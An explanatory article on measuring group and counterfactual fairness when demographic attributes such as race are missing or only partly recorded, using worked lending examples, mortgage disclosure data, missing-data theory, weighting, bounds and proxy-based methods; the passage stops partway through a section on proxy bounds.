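# Group and counterfactual fairness when demographic attributes are missing or partly recorded

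## What do group and counterfactual fairness criteria need to know about each person?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated or partly automated decisions treat people of different races, sexes, ages or other demographic groups fairly. These decisions include who gets a loan, a job interview, a dose of medicine or a visit from a fraud investigator. Among the many formal tests researchers have proposed, group fairness criteria compare how a system treats whole groups, while counterfactual fairness criteria test whether the decision about an individual would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Both require knowing each person's group, but in many real datasets that information is missing, incomplete or guessed.

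In the notation of Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, A is the sensitive attribute, the demographic characteristic across which fairness is judged. A equals a for the group generally understood to be advantaged and b for the disadvantaged group. Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable one such as an approved loan. Y is the true outcome that would justify the decision; for a loan, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Z stands for proxies, which are observed variables such as surname or address that help to guess A. We also need X for a person's other features and R, which equals 1 if the data contain that person's A and 0 if they do not.

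### Three group criteria and one worked example

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The difference between the rates is the gap:

gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in each group, and the demographic attribute A is known for all of them. The lender approves 300 people in group a and 200 in group b, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

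Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people in one group and an equal share of uncreditworthy people in the other, which can easily happen when the lender has little data on the second group. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay. Their alternatives bring in Y. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who qualify:

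P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who do not qualify (Y = 0). A perfect predictor always passes both.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants break down like this:

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 280 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| b | 175 | 75 | 25 | 225 |

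Among those who would repay, the lender approves 280 of 400 in group a and 175 of 250 in group b. Both rates are 70%, so equal opportunity holds exactly. Among those who would default it approves 20 of 100 in group a and 25 of 250 in group b, or 20% against 10%, and equalized odds fails by 10 points. The demographic parity gap is still 20 points. One set of decisions therefore yields a gap of 20, 0 or 10, depending on which rates the auditor compares. (No real lender could fill in the whole table, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.)

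The eight counts contain everything these criteria use. Each criterion is a function of a joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Demographic parity uses the joint distribution of A and Ŷ, and the other two use that of A, Ŷ and Y. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't use X or the inner workings of the model. The auditor needs counts by group but doesn't need to know which group a particular applicant belongs to. Without A, however, the two rows merge into one, with 455, 195, 45 and 305 people, and nobody can work out any of the three gaps from those totals.

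### Counterfactual fairness

Hardt and colleagues themselves demonstrate a limitation of oblivious tests by constructing two situations. In the first, the most accurate score uses A, or a stand-in for it such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would call the first score profiling but hesitate to say the same of the second. Yet Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the joint distribution of score, group and outcome is identical in both situations, so any oblivious test must give the same result for both scores.

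To tell such cases apart, one needs an account of what causes what. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, supply it with a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes. Formally the model has three parts, (U, V, F). V holds the observed variables, here A and X. U holds unobserved background factors, which nothing in V causes. F contains one equation for each observed variable:

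Vᵢ = fᵢ(the observed causes of Vᵢ, the background factors that affect Vᵢ)

Once U is fixed, the equations determine everything else. One can therefore hold a person's background factors still, replace the equation for A with "A = b", and let the change run through the remaining equations. If group membership affects schooling and schooling affects income, both may come out different, and the decision with them. Write Ŷ(A←b) for the decision that results. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a,

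P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y, and likewise for people in group b. Probabilities appear because a person's features usually leave some doubt about that person's U.

Both sides of the equation describe the same person. Kusner and colleagues distinguish this from comparing two applicants from different groups who have identical features. If group membership lowers exam scores, then two people from different groups with the same score have different background factors, and the one from the disadvantaged group has probably overcome more. The average effect of A is not enough either, because it would be zero if a system strongly favoured half the population because of A and harmed the other half equally strongly.

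Counterfactual fairness thus requires more information than the group criteria do. It needs each person's own A, which appears in the condition on both sides of the formula, so group totals are not enough. It also needs the causal model, which data alone cannot supply. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, since infinitely many sets of them fit the same observations, even those from experiments. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, point out that earlier methods assumed the full causal graph was known, which in practice it often is not.

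A decision that depends only on things the protected attribute A does not affect, directly or indirectly, is automatically counterfactually fair and can be made without knowing the person's A. Such things can be hard to find. When Kusner and colleagues applied their method to law school admissions, they judged that race and sex influenced both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, which left no observed feature to use.

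### Measuring, training and deciding

An organisation may need the demographic attribute A when it measures a fairness gap in past decisions, when it trains a model (perhaps with a penalty for unequal treatment), and when it applies the trained model to a new person. It can easily have A at one of these stages and lack it at another.

Hardt and colleagues propose a correction that takes an existing credit score and sets a separate cut-off for each group, with some randomisation where cut-offs alone cannot satisfy equalized odds. The lender needs past data on score, A and Y to choose the cut-offs, and then needs every new applicant's A to know which cut-off to use. The main method of Kusner and colleagues also needs A twice, once to fit the causal model and again to infer a new person's background factors.

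In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) call the setting "aware" if A is available at decision time and "unaware" if it is not. In the unaware setting, the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity still relies on A indirectly, through the probability of group membership given X. They report that a cruder method, guessing each person's group and applying the correction for the guessed group, generally fails. In their demonstration, it left the groups' predictions about as far apart as an uncorrected model did.

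In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census data to test what happens when A is missing at some stages but not others. The experiment hid race and sex labels from training and from later adjustment of the model, but kept all of them for evaluation. Hiding labels changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Two runs with complete labels and different random seeds disagreed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, although they also drew different samples of people, which inflated the disagreement. Tomar could make this comparison only because the labels were available for evaluation. An organisation without them at that stage cannot tell whether its recommendation was any good.

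### Why leaving the attribute out does not make a model fair

One approach to fairness is simply to delete the demographic attribute A from the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This approach also has a legal motive, because American anti-discrimination law treats using race or sex to make decisions as a distinct wrong, called disparate treatment.

It fails because other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it through many small clues combined. A model trained on past decisions or outcomes will use such clues whenever they improve its predictions, even if nobody intends it to. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the lender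 could reach the same 300 and 200 approvals with a model that was never given A.

Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate used 15 features, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Tests still found bias. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) recounts that the city revised the model, tried it in a live pilot, found that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped it.

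Deleting the protected attribute A can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses only colour will therefore overcharge that group. Adding race lets the model subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, leaving a measure of aggressiveness. If these relationships are linear, predicting from colour and race is equivalent to predicting from aggressiveness itself, which is counterfactually fair.

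Their law school study used data on 21,790 students to compare a model trained on all features with one trained without race and sex. They simulated what each model would predict if a student's race or sex were different. Changing race still shifted the predictions of the model trained without race and sex, though less than those of the full model. Changing sex had little effect on either model's predictions because sex had little influence on the scores. The test assumes that the researchers' causal model is correct.

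One might then delete the proxies as well, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lender Upstart, explains why they are hard to find. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "no" for everyone outside group b and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its overall correlation with A may be slight, but a "yes" shows that the person is in group b, and a flexible model can use that. Sharma proposes a test that checks one feature at a time for values that reveal a person's group. The test needs A, or at least an estimate of it, for the people in the data, so a lender that knows nothing about its applicants' groups cannot find out which features reveal them.

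### How the attribute falls short

Organisations often lack the demographic attribute A because the law restricts collecting it. Kallus and colleagues note that American lenders are not allowed to record race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Where organisations are allowed to ask, collecting the data costs money and many people decline to answer, some because they fear discrimination.

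The attribute A may be missing for everyone, so that R = 0 throughout, as with those credit cards. It may also be recorded for only some people. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which describes a large dataset of eye patients, reports that ethnicity was missing for 47.4% of them. An organisation may also replace A with a guess based on Z, such as a probability of race given surname and address. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, sort dozens of methods partly by whether A is completely or only partially missing, because a method that learns from known cases needs some people whose A is recorded. Generali Lince and colleagues observe that a guess computed entirely from features the model already has adds no information about A.

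When A is recorded for only some people, what we can learn about fairness depends on which people those are. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* gives this scheme as a set of short probability statements, which carry over to R as follows.

A is missing completely at random if R is unrelated to anything about the person:

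P(R = 1 | A, X, Y, Ŷ) = P(R = 1)

Demographic data would be missing completely at random if a computer fault wiped the field from randomly chosen applications. *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011) calls this a strong assumption except in studies designed in advance to leave some data uncollected.

A is missing at random if R depends only on things observed for everyone:

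P(R = 1 | A, X, Y, Ŷ) = P(R = 1 | X, Y, Ŷ)

Y belongs in this list only if the data contain it for everyone. Suppose a bank asks for A on its website but not in its branches, and records which route each applicant used. Online and branch customers may differ in many ways, but among people who used the same route, R is independent of A. The name "missing at random" is misleading because the randomness holds only after one takes the observed data into account, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) recounts complaints about the name.

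A is missing not at random if R depends on A itself, or on something else unobserved, such as a distrust of banks that is commoner in one group. Then

P(R = 1 | A, X, Y, Ŷ) ≠ P(R = 1 | X, Y, Ŷ)

and two applicants who look identical in the rest of the data may differ in their willingness to answer because they belong to different groups.

It also matters when people are asked for A. *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (2026), which concerns missing records of medical and other treatments, distinguishes missingness that depends only on features fixed beforehand from missingness that may also depend on the outcome. Similarly, if a lender asks for A before deciding, the decision cannot influence who answers. If it asks afterwards, approved applicants may be more willing to reply, in which case R depends on Ŷ. A can still be missing at random, since the lender knows Ŷ for everyone,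 but any correction has to take Ŷ into account. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) recommend asking job candidates only after they have their results, so that nobody feels pressured to answer. They consider missingness completely at random nearly impossible when disclosure is voluntary, and missingness that depends on A quite likely.

Data can sometimes rule out the most convenient case, in which values are missing completely at random. In the eye dataset, patients without a recorded ethnicity were slightly younger than the rest, with a median age of 61 against 65, and missing ethnicities became more common over time. Sex and neighbourhood deprivation made no significant difference. The compilers concluded that ethnicity was unlikely to be missing completely at random. We can't tell from those records whether patients of some ethnicities were also more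 likely to go unrecorded, because we would need to know the missing ethnicities.

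## Who leaves the attribute blank, and how does that distort a measured gap?

American mortgage records show in unusual detail whose demographic attributes are missing. Lenders are not allowed to ask for race on a credit card application, but the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires them to report mortgage applications, their outcomes, and the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Applicants can decline to give this demographic information, so the records contain the decision Ŷ for everyone but the demographic attribute A for only some. Researchers can therefore compare the people included in a fairness statistic with those left out.

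### Who goes unrecorded

Race or ethnicity was missing for 12.0% of home purchase loans in 2018 and 15.6% in 2023, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024). For refinance loans, the share rose from 16.3% to 19.1% over the same period.

Lenders reject applicants with no race or ethnicity on file more often than average. In 2023 they denied 11.3% of purchase applications from this group, compared with 9.4% of all purchase applications. For refinancing, the figures were 38.8% and 32.7%. The group's denial rate has been above average in every year since 2018, and for purchase loans in 2023 it was above average within each of the five loan types that the CFPB lists. By Bayes' rule, the 2023 rates imply that a denied purchase applicant was about 23% more likely than an approved one to have a blank record, and a denied refinancing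 applicant about 30% more likely.

A higher denial rate among applicants whose race is unrecorded doesn't by itself show that a racial comparison is distorted. Lenders denied 17.1% of Black purchase applicants and 6.8% of non-Hispanic white ones. Suppose that 44% of the unrecorded applicants were Black and the rest white, and that lenders denied each group at its usual rate. The denial rate for the unrecorded applicants would then be 11.3%, even though denial was unrelated to whether race was recorded within either group. If instead the unrecorded applicants have the same racial mix as everyone else, lenders must be denying them at a higher rate than applicants of the same race who disclosed it. The measured racial gap would be unaffected in the first case but could be distorted in the second.

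The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending, found that borrowers without demographic data tended to be richer, to borrow more, and to borrow a smaller share of the home's value than other borrowers (NCRC, 2024). They look like good risks, yet lenders reject applicants without demographic data more often than average. NCRC looked only at loans that lenders had granted, so the two findings describe different people. Both could be true if people without recorded data are a mixture, for instance of affluent people who value their privacy and weaker applicants whose lender never asked for the information.

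Many lenders seem not to ask applicants for demographic data. In a separate analysis, the CFPB found that half of lenders supply it for at least 94.3% of their records. The worst tenth omit it 4.4 times as often as the median lender. These lenders tend to be large, and they account for 79% of the incomplete records from 2018 to 2022. In 2022, more than 7,000 loan officers reported that applicants had not provided the information in at least 95% of the applications they handled, which the CFPB considers implausible. It had already fined Bank of America $12 million for routinely failing to ask and then falsely reporting that applicants had chosen not to answer.

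How people apply also affects whether the attribute is left blank. If someone declines to answer in person, the lender must try to fill in the answer from the applicant's appearance or surname, so some recorded values are guesses. The lender has no such duty for applications by phone, post or internet.

Demographic attributes can be missing far more often in health records. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's software, which reads medical files and recommends either approving an insurance request or passing it to a human reviewer. They took patients' demographics from the same files. Of 7,166 cases, 6,505 had a usable entry for sex, but only 920 (13%) had one for race.

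He and colleagues, who developed a monitoring system with the Spanish jobs platform InfoJobs, warn that job candidates' distrust may leave "sparse, biased, and incomplete samples". They advise asking for demographic data only after candidates have their results, but this could add to the problem because rejected candidates have less reason to reply.

### What happens when the blanks are left out

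Analysts usually drop the blanks and compute a complete-case estimate, which uses only people with R = 1. NCRC switched to this method in 2024. It had previously kept "No Data" as a separate category, which lowers every group's share. In the CFPB's figures, for example, Black borrowers received 8.1% of all purchase loans in 2023 but 9.6% of those with a recorded race. The choice also affects trends. Between 2018 and 2023, the non-Hispanic white share fell by 9.3 percentage points with the blanks counted and by 8.0 with them dropped.

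NCRC argues in its report for excluding borrowers without demographic data because they differ so much from the others, but that difference is a reason to worry about leaving them out. Its research director, Jason Richardson, gave a better reason in Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024). Researchers used to assume that people who withheld their race were mostly white, and Richardson now thinks they are more diverse than that. If they had the same racial mix as everyone else, dropping them would leave the racial shares of loans unchanged. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) still excludes them. According to its methods notes, about 4.7 million of 5.3 million loans in 2024 had demographic data.

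Even if the racial mix is right, the measured gap in approval rates can be wrong. A blank in A removes a person from the comparison, so the error in the gap depends on which people are removed. A blank in X, such as an unreported income, may make a prediction less accurate but still leaves the person in the correct group.

Take one group, and let p be its true approval rate. Let r₁ be the share of its approved members whose A is on record, and r₀ the share of its rejected members. Out of n people, the auditor sees n·p·r₁ approvals and n·(1 − p)·r₀ rejections. Hence

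complete-case approval rate = p·r₁ / [p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀]

If r₁ = r₀, the recording rate cancels and the result is p. This condition amounts to R being independent of Ŷ within the group:

P(R = 1 | A = g, Ŷ = 1) = P(R = 1 | A = g, Ŷ = 0), where g is a or b

Suppose that, within each group, people who leave the attribute blank receive favorable decisions at the same rate as people who report it. Then the complete-case demographic parity gap, which is computed only from people whose attribute is recorded, is unbiased and differs from the true gap only by chance. This holds even if the two groups have very different recording rates.

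When the condition fails, it is easier to see the effect in odds, the number of approvals per rejection. Dividing the approvals seen by the rejections seen gives

complete-case odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (r₁ / r₀)

so each group's odds are off by a factor of r₁/r₀. If approved members are twice as likely to be on record, the group's odds of approval appear to double.

Asking for A before the decision doesn't guarantee that R and Ŷ are independent. If richer applicants are more reluctant to answer and more likely to get the loan, R and Ŷ will still be related.

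Equal opportunity needs the same independence, but among people who qualify:

P(R = 1 | A = g, Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) = P(R = 1 | A = g, Y = 1, Ŷ = 0)

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the lender in the running example has A for 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default, whatever its decision. It still measures equal opportunity correctly, at 70% in both groups. But the measured demographic parity gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.4, because people who would repay are more likely both to have A recorded and to get the loan.

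### Three patterns of recording

The first row of this table gives the same lender's actual decisions. The other rows give the counts an auditor would see under three patterns of recording.

| Whose A is on record | Group a: approved, rejected | Group b: approved, rejected | Apparent approval rates | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300, 200 | 200, 300 | 60%, 40% | 20 points |
| 90% of a, 50% of b | 270, 180 | 100, 150 | 60%, 40% | 20 points |
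| 80% of approved, 40% of rejected | 240, 80 | 160, 120 | 75%, 57.1% | 17.9 points |
| 80%, except 40% of rejected members of b | 240, 160 | 160, 120 | 60%, 57.1% | 2.9 points |

**Recording depends only on group.** The measured gap is exactly right in this case, even though the data are missing not at random, supposedly the worst kind of missingness. "Missing not at random" describes the relation between R and A, while bias in the gap comes from the relation between R and Ŷ within groups. The missing data still distorts other statistics, such as group shares. Group a makes up 64% of the people on record but only half of all applicants.

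**Recording depends only on the decision.** The data are missing at random, since the lender knows everyone's decision. The measured approval rates are 15 and 17 points too high, but the errors mostly cancel, so the gap is only 2.1 points too small. Both groups' odds of approval double, so the odds ratio stays at 2.25, its value in the full data.

Inverse-probability weighting can repair this. The idea is to count each recorded person several times over, to stand in for similar people who went unrecorded. Each person's weight is

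weight = 1 / P(R = 1 | Ŷ)

The lender can work out these probabilities without knowing the missing values. It approved 500 people and has A for 400 of them, so each recorded approval counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. It rejected 500 and has A for 200, so each recorded rejection counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. In group a, 240 approvals become 300 and 80 rejections become 200. In group b, 160 approvals become 200 and 120 rejections become 300, so the gap is 20 points again.

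If recording also depended on X or Y, the weights would have to account for them. For mortgages, the lender is the obvious variable to include, since reporting varies so much between lenders. But weighting only works if the attribute is recorded for some people of every kind. If a loan officer leaves it blank for 95% of applicants, each applicant with a recorded attribute has to stand for 20, and if the officer leaves it blank for all of them, there is nobody to weight.

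**Rejected members of b go unrecorded more often than approved ones.** Here r₁/r₀ is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. Only b's measured approval rate rises, so a 20-point gap nearly vanishes. This could happen if a lender asked for A after announcing its decisions, and rejected members of the disadvantaged group were the least likely to reply.

Weighting by the decision does not help. The lender has A for 80% of approved applicants and 56% of rejected ones, so it counts each recorded approval as 1.25 people and each recorded rejection as about 1.79. The apparent approval rates become 51.2% and 48.3%, and the gap stays at 2.9 points. Weighting this way treats unrecorded rejected applicants as if they had the same group mix as recorded ones, but 180 of the 220 unrecorded ones belong to b.

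Missing attributes can also create a false equal opportunity gap. The lender approves 70% of those who would repay in each group, so the true gap is zero. If recording doesn't also depend on Y, the auditor sees 224 approvals and 96 rejections among those who would repay in a, and 140 approvals and 30 rejections in b, which gives rates of 70% and 82.4%. The audit would therefore show almost no demographic parity gap, when the true gap is 20 points in favour of a, and an equal opportunity gap of 12.4 points in favour of b, when there is none.

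### Can an "unknown" category help?

An auditor can report applicants with no recorded attribute as a separate group instead of dropping them. In the three patterns, the lender approved 43%, 25% and 31% of the unrecorded applicants, compared with 53%, 67% and 59% of the recorded ones. Unrecorded applicants had lower approval rates in all three, including the pattern where the measured gap is correct. An "unknown" row is therefore a useful warning, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the measured gap is wrong.

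Selvaraj and colleagues compared the two treatments, though for a narrower purpose. They measured how often their software disagreed with human reviewers, and whether this error rate differed by sex, age, race or socioeconomic status. When testing one attribute, they dropped every case in which it was missing. They adjusted for the medical guideline involved and for one other demographic attribute. If that other attribute was missing, they coded it "Unknown" and kept the case, then repeated the analysis without the "Unknown" cases.

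Excluding the unknowns mostly left the estimates and conclusions for sex, age and socioeconomic status unchanged. The exception was the analysis that controlled for race, where the exclusion cut the sample drastically. The comparisons by age and socioeconomic status became less certain, and their confidence intervals sometimes crossed the company's 5-point limit on acceptable differences. The comparison by sex became more precise.

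This checks how missing controls affect the results, but it doesn't check the race result itself, which rests on the 13% of cases with usable race data. In those cases the error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4.8 to +3.7 points. The test had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. The interval also covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the software errs differently on patients whose files omit their race.

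### Why the data cannot settle which pattern applies

Take the lender that under-records rejected members of b. Its files contain 240 approvals and 160 rejections in a, 160 approvals and 120 rejections in b, and 320 people of unknown group, of whom it approved 100 and rejected 220. At least two populations would produce exactly these counts:

- In the true one, 200 members of a and 300 of b were rejected. Rejected members of a had an 80% chance of being on record and those of b a 40% chance. The gap is 20 points and A is missing not at random.
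- In the other, about 286 members of a and 214 of b were rejected, and all of them had a 56% chance of being on record. The gap is 2.9 points and A is missing at random.

Data on a million more applicants would let the lender estimate the proportions more precisely, but both explanations would still fit them equally well. The lender can reject missingness completely at random, because the observed recording rates differ between approved and rejected applicants. To choose between the remaining explanations, it needs an assumption or new information, such as the true group of some of the 320.

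### Worst-case bounds

Without either, the lender can still work out the largest and smallest gaps that its files allow. For the largest, put all 100 unrecorded approved applicants in a and all 220 unrecorded rejected ones in b:

(240 + 100) / 500 − 160 / 500 = 68% − 32% = +36 points

For the smallest, do the opposite:

240 / (240 + 160 + 220) − (160 + 100) / (160 + 100 + 120) = 38.7% − 68.4% = −29.7 points

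The bounds run from about −30 to +36. They assume nothing about why A is missing and they do contain the true gap, but they are too wide to show even which group the lender favours. (If nobody's A were on record, the bounds would have to come from proxies instead.)

Real mortgage data give a somewhat narrower range. In the CFPB's figures for purchase applications in 2023, the approval rate was 10.3 percentage points higher for non-Hispanic white applicants than for Black applicants. Treating every approved application as a completed loan, one can estimate the number of unrecorded applicants and assign them to groups in the same way. The gap could then be anywhere from roughly −3 to +26 points. The lower end is absurd because it requires every unrecorded applicant who got a loan to be Black and every one who was refused to be white. But ruling it out still requires an assumption, even though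 only about a sixth of the records are incomplete.

Outside information can narrow the bounds. If the lender in the example learned that 500 of its applicants belonged to each group, 100 of the unrecorded people would have to be in group a and 220 in group b. The lower bound on the gap would rise from −30 points to −4, but the upper bound would stay at 36.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis reports the gap for a range of departures from a convenient assumption, rather than allowing for every possibility. If the lender assumes that approved applicants in both groups were equally likely to have their group recorded, that alone narrows the bounds on the gap to between −18 and +28 points.

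The remaining uncertainty is about rejected applicants. Let θ be the recording rate of rejected members of b divided by that of rejected members of a, and let s be the rate for a. The lender rejected 500 people, and has 160 of them on record in a and 120 in b, so

160 / s + 120 / (θ·s) = 500

For any θ this gives s, then the number of rejected people in each group, then the gap.

| θ | Recording rate, rejected members of a | Recording rate, rejected members of b | Gap |
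|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 20.0 points |
| 0.75 | 64% | 48% | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 2.9 points |
| 1.25 | 51% | 64% | −2.6 points |
| 2 | 44% | 88% | −14.3 points |

Weighting by the decision corresponds to θ = 1. If rejected members of b were at least half as likely to answer as rejected members of a, but no more likely, the gap lies between 2.9 and 20 points. The gap changes sign at θ = 1.125, so this lender favours group a unless rejected members of b were at least 12.5% more likely to answer than rejected members of a.

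The data can't determine which values of θ are reasonable. For mortgages, an auditor might use evidence on who declines to answer and which lenders fail to ask. Richardson's revised view supports a different set of values from the old assumption that people who withhold their race are mostly white.

### Using causal graphs to see what can be recovered

A causal graph can also make such assumptions explicit. It shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) adds R to the graph as a variable with its own causes. The arrows then determine which probability distributions are recoverable, meaning that one could learn them from enough incomplete data.

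If a variable causes its own missingness, its distribution generally cannot be recovered. For example, people under 20 might refuse to reveal their age, and the number who refused could not be determined from the recorded ages. The distribution of groups can still be recovered when recording depends only on group, because the lender has everyone's decision. If the lender knows that R is independent of Ŷ within groups, it can trust the approval rates of 60% and 40%. Since it approved 50% of all applicants, half of them must belong to a.

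Goel and colleagues study a more severe case, in which a lender keeps files only on people it approved in the past, so X, A and Y are all missing for everyone else. Here R indicates past approval, and Ŷ is the output of a new model that the lender wants to test. Inverse-probability weighting does not help because the data contain no rejected applicants to weight.

They first show that simply computing the new model's approval or error rates by group from such files gives the wrong answer, however many files there are. The model and the past decisions both depend on X, so the people on file are not typical of their group in the features the model uses.

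What the lender can still learn depends on how it made its past decisions. This table assumes that A affects repayment only through X.

| Who made the past decisions | Chance of repayment given X and A | Distribution of X and A among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm, using only features on file | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person who also saw something not on file, which affects repayment only through X | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
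| A person who also saw something not on file, which affects repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

The two human rows stay the same when an algorithm advises the human. If an algorithm alone made the past approvals, the chance of repayment can be recovered because, among people with the same X and A, approval was unrelated to who would repay. That may not hold when a person decides, because a person can use information that the data lack. Goel and colleagues give the example of a judge who notices whether a defendant's family has come to court, which may also predict reoffending but is not in the dataset.

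The direction of the arrows also matters. If Y causes X in the second row, as when a person's skill determines a test score, the simple estimate of Y given X and A is wrong, even though the same variables are connected.

The last column is discouraging for group fairness. A new model's approval rate in a group depends on the mix of features among all that group's applicants, and the lender can't recover that mix from the files under any of these graphs. A better estimator won't fix this, so the lender needs outside knowledge or more data.

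Goel and colleagues tested how much this matters on two standard datasets, one on income (Adult) and one on reoffending (COMPAS). They deleted training records that a simple model rated as unlikely to have a favourable outcome, left the test data complete, and trained several fairness methods. One method, which reweights the training examples, left a demographic parity gap of 7.1 points on the Adult test data when trained on the full training set and 24.1 points when trained on the censored one. On COMPAS, its gap rose from 11.9 to 23.4 points. Another method appeared to reduce the COMPAS gap to 2.3 points in the censored training data, but the gap on the complete test data was 26.5 points. The deletions were artificial because real datasets rarely come in both censored and uncensored versions, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to real lenders.

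Some of this missing data is avoidable. A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but Goel and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to discard the application. If it keeps X and A for everyone, it can run a new model on all past applicants and compare approval rates directly.

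## Can a group gap be computed if nobody's attribute is recorded?

A lender that has A on file for some applicants can bound the gap by computing it for every possible assignment of the others to groups. An American credit card company doesn't have A for any applicant. Suppose it approves 100 of its 200 applicants and knows from national statistics that about 100 of them belong to each group. Because it doesn't know which applicants belong to which group, the gap in approval rates could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points.

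Proxies connect the company's records to group membership. The company knows its applicants' surnames and addresses, and the census shows how common each group is among people with a given surname or in a given neighbourhood. This narrows the range of possible values for the gap but rarely yields a single value, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

### Two datasets with only the proxies in common

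Kallus and colleagues treat this as a problem of combining two datasets. One, the lender's file, holds Z, Ŷ and sometimes Y for each applicant, but not A. The other, typically from a census, holds Z and A but no decisions. In their illustration, the lender's file includes an applicant called Jones in ZIP code 94122 who received a loan and defaulted. According to the second dataset, people called Jones in that ZIP code are 47% white and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander. The two datasets share no personal identifier, so nobody can look up this applicant's race.

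An analyst can learn P(Ŷ, Y, Z) from the lender's file and P(A, Z) from the census. But the gap depends on how often each value of A occurs with each value of Ŷ, which neither source records.

This set-up assumes that, at each value of Z, the mix of groups among the lender's applicants matches the mix in the census, though the two datasets may differ in how many people come from each neighbourhood. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, list several reasons why census figures may be inaccurate: the census undercounts minorities, its privacy protections introduce errors, and births, deaths and moves put it out of date almost at once. The census also describes residents, not applicants. If members of b are less likely than their neighbours to apply for a card, the census overstates their share of the applicants, and this error carries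 over into any calculation that uses that share.

### One unknown in every neighbourhood

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that can be worked by hand. A lender serves two neighbourhoods, with 100 applicants in each.

| Neighbourhood | Approved in a | Approved in b | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 |
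| Low income | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 |

Within each neighbourhood, the lender's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for b than for a. Overall, however, it approves 55 of the 100 people in a and 45 of the 100 in b. The overall gap favours a by 10 points because most members of a live where approvals are common.

An auditor without A sees only the totals. The lender's file shows 73 approvals in the high-income area and 27 in the low-income one, and the census shows how many members of each group live in each. Let k be the number of approved members of a in the high-income area. The other cells follow by subtraction:

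| High-income area | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | k | 73 − k | 73 |
| Refused | 70 − k | k − 43 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The table has four unknown cells, but its totals give only three independent constraints, because the row totals and the column totals must both add up to 100. One unknown therefore remains free, however many applicants there are.

No cell can be negative, though, so k has to lie between 43 and 70. The general form of this argument is a pair of limits known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For any value z of the proxies,

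max{0, P(A = a | z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | z) − 1} ≤ P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | z) ≤ min{P(A = a | z), P(Ŷ = 1 | z)}

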